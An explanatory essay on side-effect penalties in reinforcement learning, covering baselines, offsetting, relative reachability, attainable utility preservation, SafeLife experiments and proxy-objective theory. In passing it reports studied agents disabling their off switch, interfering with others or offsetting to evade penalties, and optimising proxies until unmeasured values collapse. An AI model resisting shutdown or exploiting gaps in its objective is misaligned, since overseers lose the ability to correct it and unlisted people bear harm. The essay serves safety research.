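# Side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning and the side effects they leave unmeasured

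## What a side-effect penalty measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. A designer writes the rule for the reward to describe a task. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it delivers a parcel across an office, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Driving round the vase takes extra time and driving into it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase.

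The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. It is a negative side effect because people would object to it. The designer could subtract some reward for broken vases, but the agent could also short out the office's electrical sockets or damage its walls. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the source of the vase example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. A side-effect penalty is meant to make listing them unnecessary. It subtracts from the task reward an amount proportional to how much the agent has changed its surroundings, whatever the change. In practice, the penalty covers only the part of the change that someone has found a way to measure.

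A state describes the environment at one moment, including where the robot, the parcel and the vase are. An action is what the agent does next, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, just below 1, for each step of delay, so later rewards count for slightly less.

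### The formula and its three choices

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, bring most of the proposals in the literature under one form:

R = R_task − λ · d(state, baseline)

The penalty compares the state of the world after the agent acts with a reference state, called the baseline. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight, written here as λ, sets how much task reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of measured change. The designer must choose all three, and a poor choice of one can undermine the penalty even if the other two are chosen well.

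A made-up example shows the effect of λ. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step. The short path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the way round takes 6. Let d be the number of objects that end up moved or broken, with the penalty λd subtracted once, at the end. Every delivery moves the parcel, which reduces the reward by λ, and breaking the vase reduces it by another λ. The total reward is then 6 − 2λ for the short path, 4 − λ for the way round, and 0 for standing still. The robot drives round the vase, as intended, when λ is between 2 and 4. It breaks the vase when λ is below 2 and stands still when λ is above 4.

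Suppose the route around the vase takes 9 steps, which yields 1 − λ. The robot breaks the vase when λ is under 3 and stands still when λ is over 3, so no value of λ makes going around the best option. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried about this problem when they considered starting with a very large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They write that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, and that the next reduction might make it dangerous. The safe range may be very narrow or may not exist.

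The formula penalizes the robot even for moving the parcel, which is its task, because it does not separate intended effects from side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) handles this only through the weight on the penalty. The reward for making an omelette should be large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few steps by driving into a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

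The deviation measure can't count all physical change, because every action rearranges atoms and the rearrangement spreads. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, relay an argument against fixing this by counting only changes to large objects. An AI might work out that its actions have tipped the Earth very slightly off balance and that the planets' orbits will differ noticeably in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be a tiny change by comparison. So somebody has to decide which differences matter. Two measures discussed below are based on what the agent could still do, rather than on a list of objects. Relative reachability measures how much harder states have become to reach than they would be from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

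### Three baselines in one office

Back in the office, a colleague is eating a sandwich at her desk while the robot works.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, such as an office at the moment the robot is switched on. If a woman there is eating a sandwich, each bite moves the office further from the baseline and increases the robot's penalty, so the robot has a reason to take the sandwich away from her. Such interference stops changes that others or nature would have made, because the penalty counts them as deviations. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines the incentive precisely. A side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy does better than the default policy (doing nothing, say).

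An inaction baseline, the office as it would be now if the robot had done nothing from the beginning, removes that incentive. The colleague eats her sandwich in that office too, so the robot is not penalized for it. But the parcel never arrives there, so the robot is penalized for delivering it. Suppose the robot collects its reward on delivery and is then penalized at every further step, as the general formula allows. It can then reduce its penalty most by carrying the parcel back. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the results of one's own actions, wanted or not, to return to the baseline.

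"Doing nothing" can be defined in different ways. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI never turned on as their baseline, while Krakovna and colleagues let the agent exist and take an empty action at every step. These baselines can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues note. The no-deployment baseline is also used outside penalties. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value people would get with no agent deployed as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. By this definition, the performance of a robot that knocks over a vase and achieves nothing else is detrimental, though not catastrophic.

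A stepwise inaction baseline is the office as it would be if the robot had done nothing for the last step only. Once the parcel has arrived, the delivered parcel is part of the baseline, and carrying it back would be a new deviation, so offsetting no longer lowers the penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot nudges the vase so that it rolls slowly towards the edge of a shelf, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the fall is part of the baseline. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows from the robot's action and from inaction, with the robot idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the results.

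That repair is only partial. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the plain inaction baseline, the vase is whole in the comparison world, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door. This is the same incentive that makes the office robot carry its parcel back.

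The 2018 paper introduced its version of the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The 2020 paper, with the same two lead authors, recommends the plain inaction baseline to avoid missing delayed effects. Lindner and colleagues think neither baseline is adequate. They would let an agent undo a mere means to the task, such as the open door, but not a consequence of the task, such as the delivered parcel. They consider offsetting unsolved until somebody finds a baseline that can distinguish the two.

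### Four ways an effect goes unmeasured

A side-effect penalty may miss a side effect because its measure omits the relevant feature. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a self-driving car that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at speed and soaks the people on the pavement. A penalty on collisions and traffic offences would not cover this. The car's camera may well record the splash, but the system could still have no information that the splash is undesirable. The same paper gives the example of a robot that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that anyone minds. The way the designer describes the state also matters. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan is a constant feature of a room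 under one description and an endless series of changes under another.

A penalty can include a feature and still miss damage to it because the baseline is wrong, and adding more features doesn't fix this. Krakovna and colleagues give an example against their own method, in which a car is driving along a winding road with a passenger holding a cup of coffee. The stepwise baseline compares this car with one whose driver suddenly does nothing, so that it runs off the road and the coffee spills. Because the coffee spills in the comparison case anyway, the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better default, but concede that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the particular task.

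A penalty can also miss effects that occur after the comparison is made. A moment after someone drops a vase from a high-rise, the only change is the position of the vase, which is still intact. Rollouts help only with effects that occur within the simulated steps. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an earlier method compares the two simulated branches at a single later step, and so leaves out anything that happens after that step. They propose adding up the differences over the whole future with a discount. This covers all future effects but gives distant ones little weight. With γ at 0.99, a lasting effect that begins 500 steps from now has less than 1% of the weight of one that begins immediately.

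Finally, a side effect may be so rare that it barely changes the average penalty. Suppose a robot pushing boxes along a corridor slips on one trip in 50, and 20% of slips scratch the wall, a figure Saisubramanian and colleagues use for illustration. The robot then scratches the wall on one trip in 250. If a scratch counts as one unit and the penalty has a weight of 3, the average penalty is about 0.012 per trip. A robot that loses 1 unit of reward for every extra step won't slow down to avoid that. This is perhaps acceptable for scratches, but it is a worry for rare events that are also grave, and the agent may have no estimate of those to include in the average. An event with one chance in 100,000 per episode has roughly a 90% chance of never occurring in 10,000 training episodes, the number used in the 2018 experiments.

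Averaging over states can also obscure side effects, even those that are certain to happen. Relative reachability divides the total loss of reachability by the number of all states, so a loss that affects only a small share of them produces a small value, however much people care about those states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with the help of human feedback.

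These four can occur together, and a measure may also register an effect incorrectly. All these cases count here as unmeasured side effects.

### Residual harm and displaced harm

A penalty may leave a harm unmeasured, but that alone doesn't show whether the penalty made the harm worse. For example, if the office has a pale rug and the robot has dirty wheels, the robot could stain the rug. The penalty measures changes to the vase but not the rug, so it would miss the stain.

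If the rug lies in the doorway, the robot crosses it on either route. The penalty keeps the robot from breaking the vase, but the robot dirties the rug just as much as it would without the penalty. The dirt is residual harm, which is unmeasured harm that is as large with the penalty as without it.

Suppose the rug is instead on the longer path around the vase. Without the penalty, the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase but never touches the rug. With the penalty, it takes the longer path and damages the rug. This is displaced harm, which is unmeasured harm that increases because of the penalty when task performance is held equal. Whether the trade was a good one depends on what the vase and the rug are worth, which the robot can't determine from its reward.

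Let U(λ) be the unmeasured harm done by an agent trained with penalty weight λ, and let U(0) be the unmeasured harm done by an agent that performs the task equally well but was trained without a penalty. If the difference U(λ) − U(0) is zero, any remaining unmeasured harm is residual. If it is positive, the excess is displaced harm. If it is negative, the penalty has reduced harm that it doesn't measure.

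An example from Lindner and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake one kind of harm for the other. An AI system runs a chemical plant, earns reward for output, and pays a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic, but the penalty is the same for equal masses of either. The system therefore looks for a reaction with high output and little waste by weight, and that reaction may release mostly poison. A larger λ shuts the plant down, and a smaller one leaves the risk in place. The poison is displaced harm only if the plant would have run a reaction with heavier and safer waste without the penalty. If the toxic reaction was also the most productive one, the system would have chosen it anyway, and the poison is residual harm. We can't tell which is true from the example as it stands, or by looking at the penalised plant alone.

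The condition about equal task performance is needed because an agent that does less work also does less damage. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries without a penalty and dirties the rug 10 times, and with a penalty makes 40 deliveries and dirties it 8 times. Total damage has fallen by a fifth, so someone who looked only at the total would credit the penalty with protecting rugs, even though damage per delivery has doubled. If the agent stops working altogether, it also stops causing harm of every kind, measured or not. This happens in training. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties that a program can check automatically, removed the reward for outcomes and kept only the penalty, and task success fell to zero in every run.

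One way to hold performance equal is to compare agents that complete the same share of the same tasks. Another is to count harm only in runs that reached the goal, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does for language-model agents that handle email and calendars. Counting only successful runs can mislead, because a heavily penalised agent may succeed mainly on easy tasks where there was little to damage. Dividing harm by the amount of work done, as with the deliveries, is cruder and assumes that harm grows in proportion to work.

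### Where the problem comes from, and three views of it

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed negative side effects among their five practical research problems and proposed an "impact regularizer" as one response. They sketched both the starting-state comparison and the comparison with a passive policy, and gave the main fault of each. They related the problem to the frame problem, the old AI problem of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged, and credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact" agents. Armstrong and Levinstein published the other founding paper in 2017, though its title page is dated 2015. They had in mind a much more powerful system, one that might pursue a goal like making paperclips at the expense of everything else. They wrote its objective as a task term minus a weighted penalty for impact, and capped the task term but not the penalty, so that a large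 enough impact would outweigh any gain on the task.

Three views have since formed about how such a penalty affects the harm it doesn't measure. The first is that a general enough penalty also protects things nobody listed, because an agent can hardly do serious damage without disturbing something the penalty does measure. The second is that penalizing measured effects pushes harm into unmeasured ones, because the agent still seeks its reward and the easiest way to get it is now through effects that aren't penalized. The third is that side effects are best handled the way investors handle portfolio risk, by weighing expected gain against a measure of risk and accepting some risk in exchange for the return.

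## The case that a general penalty protects things nobody listed

The first view is that damage limits what can be done later. A robot that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it, and paint spilt on a factory floor interferes with every job that needs a clean floor. If most damage closes off options like this, a penalty on lost options will protect vases and floors without the designer having to list them, and will also cover damage that nobody thought of.

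Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argue in a 2020 paper that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Nobody knows yet what that will be, so they say the agent should keep as many options open as it can.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers mistakes in the reward function. Designers can correct the function once they see what went wrong, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked a factory's equipment. Although the designers can't specify the correct reward function in advance, broken equipment hinders many objectives, and the correct one is likely to be among them. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

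The argument depends on how often the ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with the ability to achieve others, even goals that seem unrelated. Turner and colleagues offer everyday cases, such as a hike that leaves you further from the airport, and then treat the general claim as something to test. Krakovna and colleagues are also cautious in their 2018 paper. They write that they do not claim a complete solution, because there may be bad incentives they haven't considered, and they call avoiding the known ones "a bare minimum".

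On this view, a general penalty can measure harms that nobody listed. If an agent breaks a vase, it loses the options that depended on the vase, and the penalty counts that loss even though nobody listed the vase. The only harms left unmeasured are those that remove none of the options the penalty counts, so the strength of this view depends on how the penalty counts options.

### Relative reachability

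An older approach penalises the agent for making the starting state unreachable, regardless of how much damage it does. Once a cook has broken an egg, the kitchen can't return to its starting state, so setting fire to the kitchen adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the problem. The agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it down is quicker but wedges it in a corner for good, while pushing it right leaves it movable. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. The penalty is the same for both, so the agent chooses the quicker push and wedges the box in the corner.

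Relative reachability replaces the one starting state with a count over all states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation measure is then

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

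where the sum runs over every state s and |S| is the number of states. For each state, one works out how reachable it would be from the baseline and how reachable it is now. A drop counts in full and a rise counts as zero. The measure is the average drop.

For example, an office with two vases and 10 places where the robot can stand has 40 states, since each vase is either intact or broken. With γ at 1, the robot can reach all of them as long as both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 20 states in which that vase is intact, and d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 10 states, and d is 0.75. The older measure would be 1 in both cases. With γ just below 1, reversible changes also count slightly. If a chair pushed into the corridor puts a state 7 steps away instead of 5, that state's reachability at γ = 0.99 drops from about 0.951 to 0.932.

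In an office with ten vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, breaking the second removes half of those that remain, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001 to d. The measure therefore distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking ten, but an agent that has already done a lot of damage is penalized very little for doing more.

Counting state by state has an advantage over measuring the agent's overall control. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, so that the vase breaks. The agent may have as many options as before, so a measure of their total number would miss the loss. Relative reachability detects the loss because states with an intact vase have become unreachable, and gaining states with uneaten sushi doesn't offset that.

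In the box world, relative reachability led to near-optimal behaviour with all three baselines, while the older measure failed with all three. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say isn't tractable for anything more complex than a grid world. They suggest computing it over a representative set of states instead.

### Rewards for possible future tasks

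The 2020 paper derives something very similar from the idea of a next job. Krakovna and colleagues suppose that, after the present task, the agent will receive a second one drawn at random. Each possible second task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. During the first task, the agent earns an extra reward for how well it could do the second:

r_extra(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

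Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps from s to that task's goal. D(s) is 1 once the first task is over and 1 − γ before that, because the authors treat 1 − γ as the chance that the first task ends at any given step. They set the weight β, which plays the role of λ, as high as they can while the agent still completes its task.

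Some side-effect penalties use only simple goals, on the grounds that preserving the agent's ability to achieve these also preserves its ability to achieve complicated ones. For example, if the agent spares each of two vases, it can still do a job that needs both.

In this basic form, the reward gives the agent an incentive to stop a customer from eating sushi, since eaten sushi is no use for future sushi tasks. The plain inaction baseline, an imaginary second agent that stays idle from the beginning, removes this incentive. When the future task starts, both agents head for the goal, and the real one gets its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle one needs n′, the value is γ to the power of the larger number. Suppose the task is to put flowers in the vase, and the idle agent would need 5 steps. A real agent that needs 8 steps gets γ⁸, and one that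 needs only 3 gets γ⁵, so it gains nothing by improving on the baseline. A real agent that has broken the vase can't complete the task, so it gets nothing.

In a deterministic environment, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, because the two formulas differ only by γ to the power n′, which the real agent can't change. The authors also prove that in such an environment no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. They leave open the case with chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. The agent should let that happen, but should not break the vase on the other nine visits. To do both, it would have to compare its world with the one in which the visitor made the same movements, and the authors don't see how to do that outside a simulator.

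In their experiments, an agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable did well when it could simply walk round a vase, but it caused every available side effect in tasks that required an irreversible step. The future-task agent with the idle comparison caused none and left the sushi alone. However, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values caused about 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

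### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be arbitrary, and the agent learns an action value Q for each. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards and "nothing" is the action of standing still. It is λ times the average amount by which the action changes what the agent could achieve. With one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the measure becomes much the same as relative reachability, except that it counts gains as well as losses.

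Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and can take either a shortcut that jams a box in a corner or a detour that doesn't. Let λ be 0.5.

| Action | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Value for goal 3 | Average change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Detour | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The detour makes every goal slightly harder to reach, while the shortcut ruins one goal. Even if the shortcut earns 0.5 more task reward, it scores lower overall because its penalty is 0.8 higher. The shortcut would score higher if λ were below about 0.31. The choice of goals also matters. Without the second goal, the shortcut would have no penalty and the detour would still have a penalty of 0.2, so the penalty would favour jamming the box.

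AUP counts gains in an agent's options as well as losses because Turner and colleagues want to penalise the agent for disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off has almost no options ahead of it. Disabling the switch increases its options, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty. The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support counting gains for the plain inaction baseline, under which agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch and agents penalised for any change left it alone. The drawback of counting gains is that AUP also penalises changes nobody minds.

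Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the world avoided all five side effects. Relative reachability failed on the off switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains, and they expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's choices. A version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the switch, because the benefit of staying on came too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

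The auxiliary goals in these tests were random numbers attached to states. None was about crates or people, yet five were enough in the crate world. This may be because each state describes the whole world. As a rough calculation, an agent that permanently breaks a vase loses half of all states, so there is an even chance that a random goal's best state is among them. The chance that five random goals all keep their best states is 1 in 32. But if an action closes off only 1% of states, all five will keep their best states about 95% of the time. So a few random goals should detect large losses of options fairly well and small ones badly, even if people care a lot about the small ones.

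Some harms change none of the agent's values. Suppose the robot opens and locks doors by radio, and it locks one to keep people out of its way. A colleague on the other side can't get out, but the robot can still open the door, so its three values stay at 10, 8 and 6. The average change is zero, so the penalty is zero whether λ is 0.5 or 500. A robot without any penalty would lock the door for the same reason, which makes this residual harm.

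### AUP in SafeLife

The grid worlds each had dozens of states and one possible side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns reward for a task such as building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which earn the agent nothing. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close to it.

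Assigning random numbers to billions of states would not produce a useful goal, because the agent could never learn how to pursue it. Instead, the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and its observations were used to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid to a single number, whose meaning nobody chose, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward each action made attainable. It then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, with the AUP penalty subtracted and λ rising slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

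The side-effect score compares the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement there would have been if the agent had not acted. It measures how far cells would have to move to turn one into the other. An untouched grid scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side-effect score |
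|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the best evidence for the first view. The AUP agent did more of its task and far less damage, so it didn't spare the green cells by working less. In the third row, some of the improvement may come from the agent working less. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none.

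The figures vary a good deal between runs. In a second batch on the first task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects, whereas in the table it caused 28% as many. Turner and colleagues also note that the results seem sensitive to which grids the generator produced.

It is less clear why AUP worked. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" suggests that destroying patterns may reduce the agent's ability to achieve most goals, so that measuring its ability to achieve almost any one goal would detect the loss. Two of the paper's own results fit this poorly. A second kind of arbitrary goal, made by combining the pixels at random without an autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% in the fourth task but did little in the others. And agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, although more goals had helped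 in the small grid worlds. The paper calls this surprising. It also raises the possibility that the penalty helped partly by speeding up learning, which would have nothing to do with preserving the agent's options.

The score counts only green cells, so an agent that spared the green patterns and wrecked many yellow ones would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can protect something its designers never named in it, but not what happened to everything else. The paper adds that an agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways that its own action values don't reflect, and that developers should not rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

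These results date from 2020 and come from small networks playing a game. Later researchers have kept the penalty's form but changed its inputs. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that the original penalty requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to choose λ. They compare scores from outside evaluators and adjust λ as harm occurs.

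### The agent's options and other people's welfare

Relative reachability, future-task rewards and AUP all measure what the agent could do, whereas people care about what happens to them. The two often change together, and defenders of these measures can fairly point out that this includes some of the worst cases. If a robot kills someone, every state in which that person is alive becomes unreachable, and a measure over all states would count that loss.

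The trouble is with harm that the agent could reverse but has no reason to. A theorem in the appendix to the SafeLife paper shows how lightly AUP treats such harm. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back again, with neither trip taking more than k steps. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the best total reward from the two states then differs by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

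With γ at 0.99 and k at 5, the bound is about 4.9 out of a possible 100. Turner and colleagues count this in AUP's favour, because a robot should be free to move crates about as long as it could put them back. The bound also holds for the correct reward function that nobody has written down. But it only covers what the robot could still achieve if it went back and undid the change. Because the robot that locked the door could unlock it within a few steps, the penalty gives it almost no reason to do so, even though the colleague needs the door unlocked.

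Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make this objection and propose a remedy. They note that earlier methods consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities, and they add the expected future reward of others. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ · (its own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(final state).

Each V is a value function that somebody else might have, giving the total reward they could expect from that state onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The two weights set how much the agent's own reward and other people's expected reward count.

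One experiment uses a grid world where agents make boxes. Making a box requires wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. An agent that leaves with the key keeps every option the key gives it, so a measure of its own options shows little loss, but the next agent can't make its box. In one version, two agents work at the same time and the first has α₁ = 1.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
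|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. If α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent also lets the second go first, losing 8 points and saving the second 8. The first agent could have avoided the worst of the harm by giving up only 1 point, but it had no incentive to do so.

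With a larger weight, the agent starts to do more than avoid side effects. In another of their examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner hates trespassers. With no weight on the owner, the agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to go round too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start. They acknowledge that even then the best policy might do some harm and just enough good to balance it.

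The designer also has to choose how to combine the other agents' prospects. In one example, those agents share a doll. If the reward is based on their average prospects, the learning agent puts the doll near most of them. If it is based on the worst-off agent, the learning agent puts the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. If the reward gives no credit for improvements, the learning agent leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would hurt one of the others.

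This remedy loses part of the first view's appeal because it needs a distribution over other people's value functions, whereas a penalty on the agent's options needs no knowledge of what anyone wants. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tried to work out how to obtain a realistic distribution, or how to compare rewards that different agents measure on different scales. They warn that if the distribution is wrong, people may believe a policy protects others when it doesn't. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who is around, but the remedy doesn't protect anyone whose interests are missing from the distribution.

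In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to do without other people's value functions. Their grid world is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, but its task reward doesn't depend on the vats or anyone inside them. Like AUP, their method learns values for a set of random goals. It penalises each action by the average amount the action lowers those values compared with doing nothing. An empathy term also applies the same value functions from the other person's position and rewards the agent for raising those values.

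In one layout, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest path to the goal.

| Agent's reward | Episodes in which it rescued the person |
|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 0.3% |
| Task, penalty and empathy term | 99.8% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued the person by accident, because the vat was in its way. In a layout where the vat stood off the path, it rescued nobody. Adding the side-effect penalty kept the vat whole, as intended, but the person stayed inside, so a rescue that had been nearly certain almost never happened. The penalty removed a lucky benefit, which isn't quite displaced harm, because the person was trapped before the agent arrived and would have stayed there if it had done nothing. Still, a measure that compares each action with doing nothing counts the vat and gives no weight to the person.

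With the empathy term, the agent saved the person in every layout that had one, even when this meant a detour, and it still spared empty vats. Tong and colleagues see an advantage over *Be Considerate* in that their agent needs no rewards or values from anyone else. It has to learn them from its own experience, though, and they designed the world to make that possible. An agent that steps into a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. They defend using the agent's values for other people by arguing that both share the same environment and can expect similar outcomes from it. That holds for a vat that traps people and robots alike, but a robot that can work in smoke would learn from its own experience that a smoke-filled room is as good as any other.

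## The case that penalising measured effects pushes harm into unmeasured ones

The robot locks its colleague in with or without a side-effect penalty. According to the second view, a penalty can also make unmeasured harm worse.

Most of the theory behind this view concerns proxy objectives, which depend on only some of the things people care about, rather than penalties specifically. A side-effect penalty adds a few more of those things to the proxy, and the theory helps to work out what happens to the rest.

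### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the state of the world as a list of attributes that people value. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so past some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

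Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility, the measure of how good a state is for people, is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, while revenue is easy. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy. Each time, utility rose at first, then fell, and ended lower than it began.

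The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system, which maximises revenue alone, starts at (2, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 17. The squares add up to 79, which leaves room to raise A to 5 without lowering the others. Utility rises to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, revenue can rise only if B, C or D falls. If the system lowers all three equally, utility is back down to 17 when A reaches about 8.81. At the end A is 10, the others are 0, and utility is 10.

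Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't include is at its floor. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its floor. The agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does include. This raises the proxy, so the earlier state can't have been final. In the example, a system at (8, 0, 0, 6) has used up its whole budget. If it lowers well-being from 6 to 5, it can raise revenue from 8 to 8.66. Utility falls by 0.34, but the proxy rises because it omits well-being.

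Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving some attributes to their floors may not be a bad outcome, since people might not mind it much. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every u, a low enough floor for that attribute means that optimising the proxy eventually reduces utility to u or below.

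The proof that compactness leads to this result uses the same swap. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor leaves room, the agent can raise that score further by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps improving its proxy score therefore eventually ends up in states worth less than u.

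The condition is plausible where returns diminish. In the recommender, allocating a small amount of the budget to revenue adds utility at a rate of 0.25 when A is 2, but only about 0.06 when A is 8. Taking the same amount from an attribute at 5 reduces utility at a rate of 0.1. The trade therefore raises utility at first but lowers it later, while the proxy rises throughout.

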